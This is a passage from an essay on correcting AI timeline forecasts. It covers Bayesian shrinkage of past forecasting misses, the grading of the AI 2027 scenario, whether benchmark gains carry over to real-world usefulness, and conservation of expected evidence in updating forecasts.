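
Todd found that the heads of AI companies made the opposite error and overestimated progress. He writes that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That is a speed factor between 0.33 and 1.

### A worked estimate

The following list is invented. A forecaster has sorted her old milestones into six independent groups by subject, and every milestone has arrived.

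| Group | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Log miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics | 6 | 9 | −0.4 |
| Games | 5 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| Speech and images | 8 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Writing | 10 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Coding | 10 | 3 | 1.2 |

The log misses average 0.4, and *e*^0.4 is about 1.5, so on average AI moved one and a half times as fast as she expected. Their standard deviation is 0.6. To find out how far the average might be off by chance, divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of groups. This gives a standard error of 0.6/√6, or 0.245. Two standard errors either side of 0.4 run from −0.09 to 0.89, or speed factors from 0.9 to 2.4. The list therefore fits both no bias and a bias that would more than halve every wait. (With only six groups the proper range is wider still, roughly 0.8 to 2.8.)

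If she used 1.5 unadjusted, she would be treating these six groups as all she knows about forecasting. She also knows that forecasters in other periods have erred in both directions, as Simon's chess forecast and the 2022 survey show. She can express this as a prior, a distribution for the bias before she looks at her own record. Suppose it is centered on no bias and has a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the speed factor is between 0.74 and 1.35.

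Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the record as a weighted average. Each weight is one divided by the square of the uncertainty:

- The prior has a weight of 1/0.3², or 11.1.
- The record has a weight of 1/0.245², or 16.7.

The record therefore has 60% of the total weight, and the estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24, which is a speed factor of about 1.27. Statisticians call the move from 0.4 to 0.24 shrinkage. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√(11.1 + 16.7), or 0.19, so speed factors from about 1.05 to 1.54 are within one standard deviation. There is roughly a 90% chance that her forecasts were biased toward being too late.

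Shrinkage corrects for the way an extreme average from a small sample is more likely than not to be partly luck. But the amount depends on the prior, which is a matter of judgment:

| Prior for the bias | Estimate | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centered on 0, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Centered on 0, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Centered on 0, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
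| Centered on 0.2, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.38 |

A defender of the correction could argue for the last row, because the forecasts made closest to today's have mostly predicted progress later than it came. But those forecasts may already be in her list, in which case the same misses would count in both the prior and the record. A prior taken from other forecasters and periods avoids this.

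Dependence between the groups, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If every pair of groups had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average would double, and the estimate would fall to 0.17, which corresponds to a speed factor of 1.19.

One very large miss can have little effect on the estimate. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. He thinks AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though the proof still awaits formal validation. It would then have taken under two years instead of about 29, a log miss of roughly 2.8. Adding a miss of this size as a seventh group would raise the average from 0.4 to 0.74, a speed factor of 2.1. But it would also raise the standard deviation from 0.6 to 1.06, and the standard error to 0.40. After shrinkage, the estimate would be 0.27, almost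 the same as before, because a result so far from the others also makes the average much less certain.

The six groups provide even less evidence about whether her distributions were too narrow. A sample standard deviation of 0.6 from six values is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5. She has enough evidence to shift her distribution modestly, but not to determine how wide it should be.

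### AI 2027

The best-documented attempt to rescale a forecast in this way is based on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025 with dated predictions for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and much else. They later described their method as writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, estimating how fast events were following it, and adjusting the remaining dates by that speed. Their first adjustment moved the dates later.

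AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the dates the group reported. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

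The 65% figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

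The estimate also depended on how the group averaged its results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less central. That is a sensible reason, but the same people wrote the forecasts, graded them and chose the averaging method.

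In the latest full grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that actual progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. At that pace, they calculate, AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027. The milestone is the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 60% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach it in early 2028.

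Part of the change from 65% came from the AI Futures Project changing what it graded. It dropped the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had fallen far short, and those for computing power in late 2025. It also split its estimate of how much AI speeds up software research into a public and an internal figure. That measure remained far behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of where AI stood when the scenario began. The group's largest error was on public concern about AI, and it wondered whether it should have chosen a better survey question. Changing the question now would make the grade less reliable, since the result is already known.

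A pace of 65% or 75% doesn't show that the forecasters' own medians were too early, because the scenario was never their median. They say 2027 was their single most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario and reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Counting from publication to the middle of each year, that move lengthened the wait from 27 months to 39. If events had followed his median, they would have run at about 70% of the scenario's pace, which is close to the grades it received.

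The forecasters treat the pace as one input among several. In August Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it, to November 2027. Three other methods, which extrapolate coding speedups, revenue and task length, had already given him similar dates. Eli Lifland separately corrected toward later dates. The group's earlier model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, by December 2028, but he had used 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead mostly widened his range of dates. The model gave Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and used 60% and 80%.

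Three months later, all of them expected a more demanding milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Nineteen months after the scenario was published, a five-month lead means this acceleration has come about 1.25 times as fast as predicted. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. A single miss like this could mean that the model's forecast was centered too late or that its range was too narrow, and their first attempt to find the cause reached no strong conclusion.

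The 1.25 comes from one measure, and other measures give different results for the same months. According to Todd, the largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion in the scenario. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI four times out of five grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Dividing the remaining waits by the pace from Naam's measure would move the dates later, while using the revenue and acceleration figures would move them earlier.

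## Judging whether benchmark misses carry over to transformative AI

The 0.24 estimate in the worked example measures how much later a forecaster's predicted milestone dates were than the actual dates. She can apply it to transformative AI only if whatever made the milestones arrive early is also bringing transformative AI closer.

A milestone can arrive earlier than forecast because AI as a whole is moving faster than the forecaster thought, in which case transformative AI is probably nearer too. But the milestone may also have been easier than it looked, or easier for companies to train a model on, and then its early arrival is evidence about very little else.

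It can be hard to tell which happened, even afterwards. Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%, but the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and many of the problems turned out to need only routine calculation. Part of the jump came from an easy test and a weak earlier attempt. As with the Olympiad medal, though, the forecasts look worse because AI already had the ability.

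### Chess and Go

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second on chips IBM had designed for the game. Someone who shared Hofstadter's view would have greatly shortened their AI timeline that year, and nothing in the next two decades would have justified the change.

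Go is harder to classify. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years later. Coulom's guess therefore had a log miss of about 1.7, or a speed factor of about 5.5.

The surprise reflected progress beyond one game, because DeepMind soon adapted the method to chess and shogi. But board games have exact rules, and a program can practice them by playing itself millions of times, while neither is true of folding laundry. The 2016 AI Impacts panel put laundry-folding about five and a half years away. Dividing that by AlphaGo's factor would have given 2017, but robots still couldn't do it in 2023. Someone who took AlphaGo as a sign that neural networks were about to improve quickly at everything would have been roughly right about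 text but wrong about robots.

### The transfer weight

The two explanations can be written as a sum:

*b* = *g* + *s*

Here *b* is the average log miss on milestones, and *g*, the shared speed, is how much faster AI as a whole is moving than the forecaster expected. The benchmark-specific part, *s*, covers whatever makes benchmarks as a class arrive early, such as targeted training. It excludes one-off accidents, such as an easy Olympiad paper one year, because these average out over a long list of milestones.

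She can estimate *b* from her record, but not *g* or *s* separately. What she can do is say how uncertain she was about each before looking. If both are centered on zero and unrelated, with variances *V*g and *V*s (a variance is the square of a standard deviation), then her best estimate of the shared speed is

*g* = *w* × *b*, where *w* = *V*g / (*V*g + *V*s)

This *w* is the transfer weight. Each part's share of the miss is proportional to how uncertain she was about that part. If she were sure that benchmarks had no peculiarities, *V*s would be zero and the whole miss would carry over.

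In the worked example, the prior for the bias had a standard deviation of 0.3, so its variance was 0.09. Suppose she splits that variance equally, with 0.045 for each part. The transfer weight is then 0.5, so half of the 0.24 shift carries over to transformative AI. That leaves a shift of 0.12, or a speed factor of 1.13 instead of 1.27.

Equal variances are a convention for someone who has no view. Other ways of dividing the same 0.09 give the following results.

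| Shared variance | Benchmark-specific variance | Transfer weight | Shift | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0675 | 0.0225 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.06 |

If she raises one variance and leaves the other at 0.045, her prior widens and her estimate of the bias rises. Doubling either variance raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.28. If she doubles the benchmark-specific variance, the weight is one third and the shift is 0.09, and if she doubles the shared variance instead, the weight is two thirds and the shift is about 0.18.

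She might also doubt that *s* is centered on zero. Companies deliberately train for benchmarks, so she could expect benchmarks to beat her forecasts by, say, 0.1 for that reason alone. With equal variances, the shift then falls from 0.12 to 0.09.

Splitting the miss also adds uncertainty. With equal variances, the standard deviation of the shared speed is about 0.18, so one standard deviation either side of the estimate spans speed factors from 0.94 to 1.35. She was about 90% sure that her milestone dates were too late, but she can be only about 75% sure that her date for transformative AI is too late.

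More benchmarks wouldn't help her choose the weight, *w*. With infinitely many benchmarks averaging 0.4, she would know *b* exactly and the shift would be 0.2, but *w* would still be 0.5 because every benchmark contains the same *s*. She has to get the weight from an argument about how transformative AI will arrive or from measurements of AI's effects outside the tests.

### The case for a high weight

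If transformative AI arrives because AI systems take over AI research, then coding and mathematics matter far more than physical tasks such as laundry. Eli Lifland describes this route in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. In the scenario he co-wrote, AI speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. Better systems then do research faster, which produces still better systems, and about a year after coding is automated they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. Robots that build more robots follow in 2028.

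On this route, the slowest tasks don't hold anything up, because machines that are already superhuman work on them afterwards. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's intuition when the project began was that AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps. A forecaster who agrees should care most about whether the dates she predicted for coding milestones were too late.

In the invented list, the coding and mathematics groups have an average log miss of 0.85, more than twice the average for all six groups. But two groups provide little evidence, so with the same prior and scatter, shrinkage reduces 0.85 to 0.28, barely above the original 0.24. The research route therefore affects the correction mainly through the transfer weight. On that route, the misses are on the tasks that are supposed to bring about transformative AI, so more of them should carry over.

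Revenue is the other argument for a high weight, since customers pay for useful work, not test scores. Forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, took part and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, but she expected revenue of about $17 billion when the actual figure was roughly $30.5 billion. She calls this pattern the reverse of the conventional wisdom. The survey's outdated starting figure probably accounts for part of her revenue miss.

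But this pattern doesn't quite support a high transfer weight. If benchmark misses carried over to AI's real-world effects, forecasters who overestimated benchmarks should have overestimated revenue too. Cotra overestimated benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Her revenue miss is a reason to expect real-world effects sooner, but she would have to estimate that correction from revenue itself, using only one year of data from three companies.

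### The case for a low weight

Transformative AI on the scale of the industrial revolution may need AI to do nearly everything, including the hardest tasks, in which case the date depends on the slowest task. If AI needs four years to master writing, three for coding and nine for robotics, and the world changes only when it has all three, then halving the waits for writing and coding still leaves the change nine years away. A forecaster who holds this view should look at the robotics group in the invented list, which has a log miss of −0.4. After shrinkage, a single group with that miss gives a correction of −0.08, which would move her date slightly later.

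In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) objects to how companies achieve high scores. They buy training exercises for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and pay experts to write questions and model answers. People don't have to rehearse every program they may one day use. Patel concludes that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. In his example, part of a biologist's work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a company could easily train a model for that. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training pipeline for each small task in each job.

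This is the strongest form of the benchmark-specific explanation, since it implies that companies can reach almost any milestone sooner once somebody turns it into a test. As a result, Patel says, models keep getting "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", yet "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict."

Patel also responds to people who accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. It can't, so he had underestimated how much such work involves. Someone who made that mistake underestimated both how fast AI would improve and how far it had to go. Correcting the first error makes the forecast date for transformative AI earlier, while correcting the second makes it later. Correcting only for speed leaves the second error in place. But forecasters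 who have since raised their estimate of the distance, as Patel has, don't need to adjust for it again.

Patel reads AI laboratories' low revenue as a sign of AI's limited ability, not merely of companies being slow to adopt it. He argues that an AI that worked like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read a firm's documents in minutes. He put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. Epoch AI counted $30.4 billion in revenue for three companies at the end of 2025, which puts the gap closer to three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports Patel's contrast, but that revenue may be an exception because it grew faster than either camp predicted.

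Patel's example of robotics can support either side. With very little training, people can remotely operate today's robots to do useful work, so he thinks robotics needs a better way of learning rather than better machines. If so, robotics and office work lag for the same reason, and one advance could end both lags. Scores on coding tests would be a poor guide to whether that advance comes early or late.

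### Lifland and Erdil

Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as two people who disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. In the spring of 2025, Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance of it within ten.

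Erdil argues that no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work, so people extrapolate their general impression of how intelligent AI is, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do most jobs. He prefers to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. He estimates that worldwide wages for work that people could do remotely total about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run exponential rate. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since then, adjusted for inflation.

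He also thinks that the research route is harder than it looks, for two reasons:

- A researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much earlier.
- Progress also needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world, and neither grows just because there are more researchers.

He therefore gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in AI software will speed up tenfold for several months while computing power no more than doubles. He calls his own arguments "not very strong" and says that if they fail, such an acceleration is about as likely as not.

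Another of his arguments bears on the transfer weight. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step work such as online research. This pattern fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. If it continues, AI will master the remaining tasks later and with a smaller advantage over people, and forecasts based on the tasks it has already mastered will be too optimistic.

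Erdil also thinks that extrapolating from current abilities can make forecasts too late. A month earlier, in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he pointed to a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which are now among AI's best-known abilities, so extrapolating from it would have badly underestimated the next decade of progress. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he would estimate the difficulty from the computing power and data that a human brain needs, and on that basis he thought human-level AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. So even if benchmark misses can be a poor guide to transformative AI, forecasts of it may still be too late for other reasons.

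Events since then have favored Lifland on revenue. Erdil wrote in April 2025 that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and the revenue of the three companies in the AI Digest survey grew 4.8-fold in the first of those years. Lifland's colleagues Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both took part in the survey, did less well on the benchmarks closest to AI research. AI Futures Project reports that, relative to other forecasters, they did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. Epoch AI adds that the tasks in RE-Bench are unusually clean, because they give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

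### From passing tests to finished software

Researchers have measured the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness most carefully in software. AI has also advanced furthest in software, so the gap is probably wider in other fields.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, which marks a model's code as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. METR paid four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR measured the AI's results relative to that rate. Even so, the AI's approval rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than its benchmark score, and about half of the changes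 that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

A gap of constant size would matter little for the transfer weight. If usefulness always trails the benchmark by a year, a benchmark score that comes three years early still means usefulness three years early. The weight should fall only if the gap is growing. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores did (standard error 5.5). When it kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is hardly any evidence of a growing gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also notes that the models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can respond to a reviewer.

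Benchmark flaws can also lower scores. OpenAI notes that projects write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject code that solves the problem in a different way. Scores can also move without any change in the models. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run models on the benchmark and changed the limits on how much text they can process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly as a result. A forecaster who counted that improvement as a miss would be mistaking a change in the test setup for progress in the models.

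METR has also timed programmers on tasks they listed from their own open-source projects, deciding at random whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A second experiment began that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off.

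Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

| Tools adopted | Saved code changes ("commits") | Software releases |
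| --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | about +40% | about +10% |
| Autocomplete and agents of both kinds | about +180% | about +30% |

The agents either work alongside the programmer or complete whole tasks alone. The number of projects that people worked on rose by 50% with all the tools. Demirer and colleagues also found that, in four app stores, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

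Their explanation is that a person still has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide to release it. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and their estimate is very low, at 0.25. Suppose, for example, that code and human review matter equally for a release. At that elasticity, doubling the amount of code without more review raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Faster coding would then help very little until AI also takes over the reviewing.

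The study's figures also allow a rough check on the transfer weight. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in releases was about 31% of the gain in commits for autocomplete and about 25% for all the tools together. If that ratio holds, a forecaster who underestimated AI's effect on coding should have underestimated its effect on releases by only about a quarter as much. This supports a weight nearer 0.25 than 0.5, at least for effects that depend on finished products. But releases are only one step closer to transformative AI than commits are. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, including everything AI laboratories build for their research.

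Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar contrast using a different method. They trained a program to recognize AI-written code in 30 million commits by 170,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. Their data are older and cover fewer of the agents that write whole programs, which probably explains part of the difference from Demirer and colleagues.

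For Lifland's route, the most important measurements come from inside the AI companies, and they conflict. METR's report on Anthropic suggests faster progress than Naam's reading of OpenAI's data. Staff estimates of their own speed are even weaker evidence. METR found them quite unreliable in its first experiment. A later METR survey (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, but METR warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Programmers in the second experiment also said that AI had changed which tasks they chose, so someone could finish twice as many tasks without doing work worth twice as much.

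### How much the disagreement matters

A forecaster who isn't sure which route transformative AI will take can average the weights she would use for each route, according to how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she would use a weight of 0.75 if transformative AI comes through automated research and 0.25 if it needs the whole economy. If she thinks the two routes are equally likely, her weight is 0.5 again. If she gives the research route Erdil's 10% probability, her weight is 0.3, for a shift of 0.07 and a speed factor of 1.07. If she gives it 80%, her weight is 0.65, for a shift of 0.16 and a speed factor of 1.17.

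The difference between those two corrections is small. In the spring of 2025, Lifland's median was about six years away and Erdil's was about 20, more than three times as far. Almost none of that disagreement comes from how they would treat past benchmark misses, so agreeing on how much those misses carry over would barely bring their dates closer. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will soon automate its own research should move her date by much more than the correction would.

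## Testing whether a forecast will shift predictably

The theorem behind the coherence argument is sound, but it rules out much less than people who cite it often assume. Under the argument, a forecaster who expects to hold an earlier timeline next year should adopt it today. This would let her skip most of the work described so far, including grading old milestones and choosing a transfer weight.

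### Conservation of expected evidence

Let *H* be the claim that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036, and let *E* be something the forecaster might observe next year, such as an AI system running a research project alone. She will either observe it or not, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*)

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Here P(*H* | *E*) is the probability she would give *H* after observing *E*. The second line is the average of the two probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This average equals her current probability, which is the theorem. The same proof works for any number of possible observations.

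According to the Alignment Forum's reference page on conservation of expected evidence, the theorem is also called the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it the newer name in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where he writes that "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence." His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she shortens her timeline after an impressive new model and also shortens it after a quiet year because she assumes the companies must be hiding something.

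Advice on the Alignment Forum for anyone who can foresee revising her forecast is to update now: "Once you know your destination, you are already there." This applies only to the revision she expects on average. Yudkowsky's essay includes that condition, but people tend to leave it out when they repeat the argument.

### Knowing the likely direction

A forecaster can be fairly sure which way her next revision will go and still be coherent. Suppose her probability is 30% now, with an 80% chance of rising to 36% next year and a 20% chance of falling to 6%. Its expected value next year is 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 6% = 30%, the same as her current forecast. Moving to 36% now would ignore the 20% chance of a fall.

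In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more extreme case. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper is also 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero balances this.

Questions with a deadline routinely produce this pattern. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, the probability that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If nothing happens in the first year, the probability falls to 37%. After five uneventful years it is 23%, and after nine it is 5%. There is a 60% chance that the forecaster will lower her estimate every year until it reaches zero, and anyone watching could predict each step. A 5% chance each year of a jump to 100% balances these small declines.

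Gregory Lewis argues that such trails are generally normal. Whenever a forecaster leans one way and expects to learn more, he says, she should expect most of the new evidence to agree with her. If she gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, she probably thinks the next poll is more likely to be good for him than bad. A good poll might raise her forecast to 63% and a bad one might lower it to 54%. If she thinks a good poll is twice as likely, her average forecast after the poll is still 60%. Several good polls in a row would then raise her forecast steadily, and to someone reading her old forecasts, she would seem to have been slow to accept the obvious.

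Lewis also applies this to quantities, and timelines are an example. The running example's distribution has a long tail, so its average wait (24 years) is well above its median (16). If the forecaster learned the true date tomorrow, it would have about a 68% chance of being earlier than her average. Her average date is therefore more likely to move earlier than later, but this is balanced by a smaller chance that it will move later by much more.

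The passage of time pushes the other way. Suppose five years pass without transformative AI or any other relevant news. She has to remove the 10% probability she had given those years, which moves her median from the end of 2042 to about the end of 2044. Which effect is larger depends on how much she learns in the meantime, so we can't say in general which way a coherent timeline should drift.

### Why medians can drift

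The theorem applies to probabilities and to averages. It doesn't apply to medians, and almost all published timelines are medians.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI arriving in 2030 and 40% to 2060, and expects to find out next year which it is. Her median today is 2030. Her median next year has a 60% chance of being 2030 and a 40% chance of being 2060, which averages 2042. She therefore expects her median to move twelve years later on average, even though she has made no error. If she instead gives 40% to 2030 and 60% to 2060, her median today is 2060 and her expected median next year is 2048, so she expects it to move twelve years earlier, again without having made an error.

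A forecaster who says "I expect my median to be earlier next year" has not necessarily contradicted herself. To check, she needs to restate the expectation as a probability of arrival by a fixed date.

### How far a forecast can move

Coherence limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large rise in their own probability. Carlsmith's rule is that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability for something will ever grow *x*-fold. A doubling can have at most a 50% chance, and a tenfold rise at most a 10% chance. Equivalently, the chance of ever rising from probability *p* to a higher probability *q* is at most *p*/*q*.

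To see why, suppose the forecaster stops looking at evidence as soon as her probability reaches *q*, and let *c* be the chance that it does. Her final probability is at least *q* with chance *c* and at least zero otherwise, so its average is at least *c* × *q*. That average has to equal *p*, so *c* can't be more than *p*/*q*.

A coherent forecaster at 30% can put at most a 75% chance on ever reaching 40%, so she can't be sure of getting there. The 80% chance of rising to 36% in the earlier example is close to the limit of 83%.

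The rule for falling probabilities is different. Applying the bound to the chance that the event does *not* happen shows that the chance of ever falling from *p* to *q* is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). A forecaster at 10% may think it up to 95% likely that she will one day be at 5%. She can therefore coherently think that a low probability will probably halve, but not that it will probably double. Someone who thinks that transformative AI is very unlikely in the next few years will normally grow more skeptical over time.

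The bound also gives a limit for medians. A forecaster's median is at or before a given date when she gives at least a 50% chance of arrival by that date. So the chance that her median will ever be that early is at most twice her present probability of arrival by then. The running example gives these limits:

| Median moves to this date or earlier | Present probability of arrival by then | Highest coherent chance of such a move |
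| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2029 | 3% | 6% |
| End of 2031 | 10% | 20% |
| End of 2036 | 30% | 60% |

These limits include the cases in which transformative AI arrives by the date. If someone holds the running example's forecast but privately thinks she will quite likely be talking about 2031 soon, as many people around her already are, she should probably raise her 10%.

### Checking one's own forecast

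Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In a report on the risk of an AI catastrophe, he estimated a 5% chance of one by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI systems of the relevant kind would exist by then. Together these implied that, if he saw such systems, he would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 92%. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He had estimated the risk without asking what he would think of it in the future he considered most likely.

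The same check works for timelines. The forecaster lists a few things she might learn over the next year, gives each a probability, and writes down the chance she would then give transformative AI by the end of 2036. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will do most of the programming at a leading company. If it does, she would give transformative AI by 2036 a 45% chance. If it doesn't, she would give it 15%. The average is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 15, or 33%, but her current forecast is 30%. At least one of the four numbers has to change, but the theorem doesn't determine which. She may decide that 45% would be an overreaction, lower it, and keep her 30%.

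The argument works only if the forecaster trusts her later judgment. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying who knows that he will think a crash far more likely once he is on board. That gives him no reason to raise his estimate before he leaves home. On AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. But a forecaster who knows that she always gets carried away for a few weeks after a new model comes out can expect to shorten her timeline after the next release without shortening it now. She should also expect to lengthen it again a few weeks later.

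### Yudkowsky's case against long timelines

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue, Yudkowsky uses the coherence argument against Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a neural network comparable to the human brain, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Her median was around 2050. Yudkowsky argues that this was predictably too late because people in 2050 would know cheaper ways of building AI than people in 2020 could think of, and "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way." Whatever they learned would lower the estimated cost, so the forecasters should have lowered it in advance.

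He says he learned this from experience. More than once he had studied a subject, changed his mind, and realized that nearly any specific fact about it would have moved him the same way. When the character who represents Open Philanthropy says that it didn't expect to convince him, he replies that "if I'd predicted I'd update from hearing your argument, I would've updated already."

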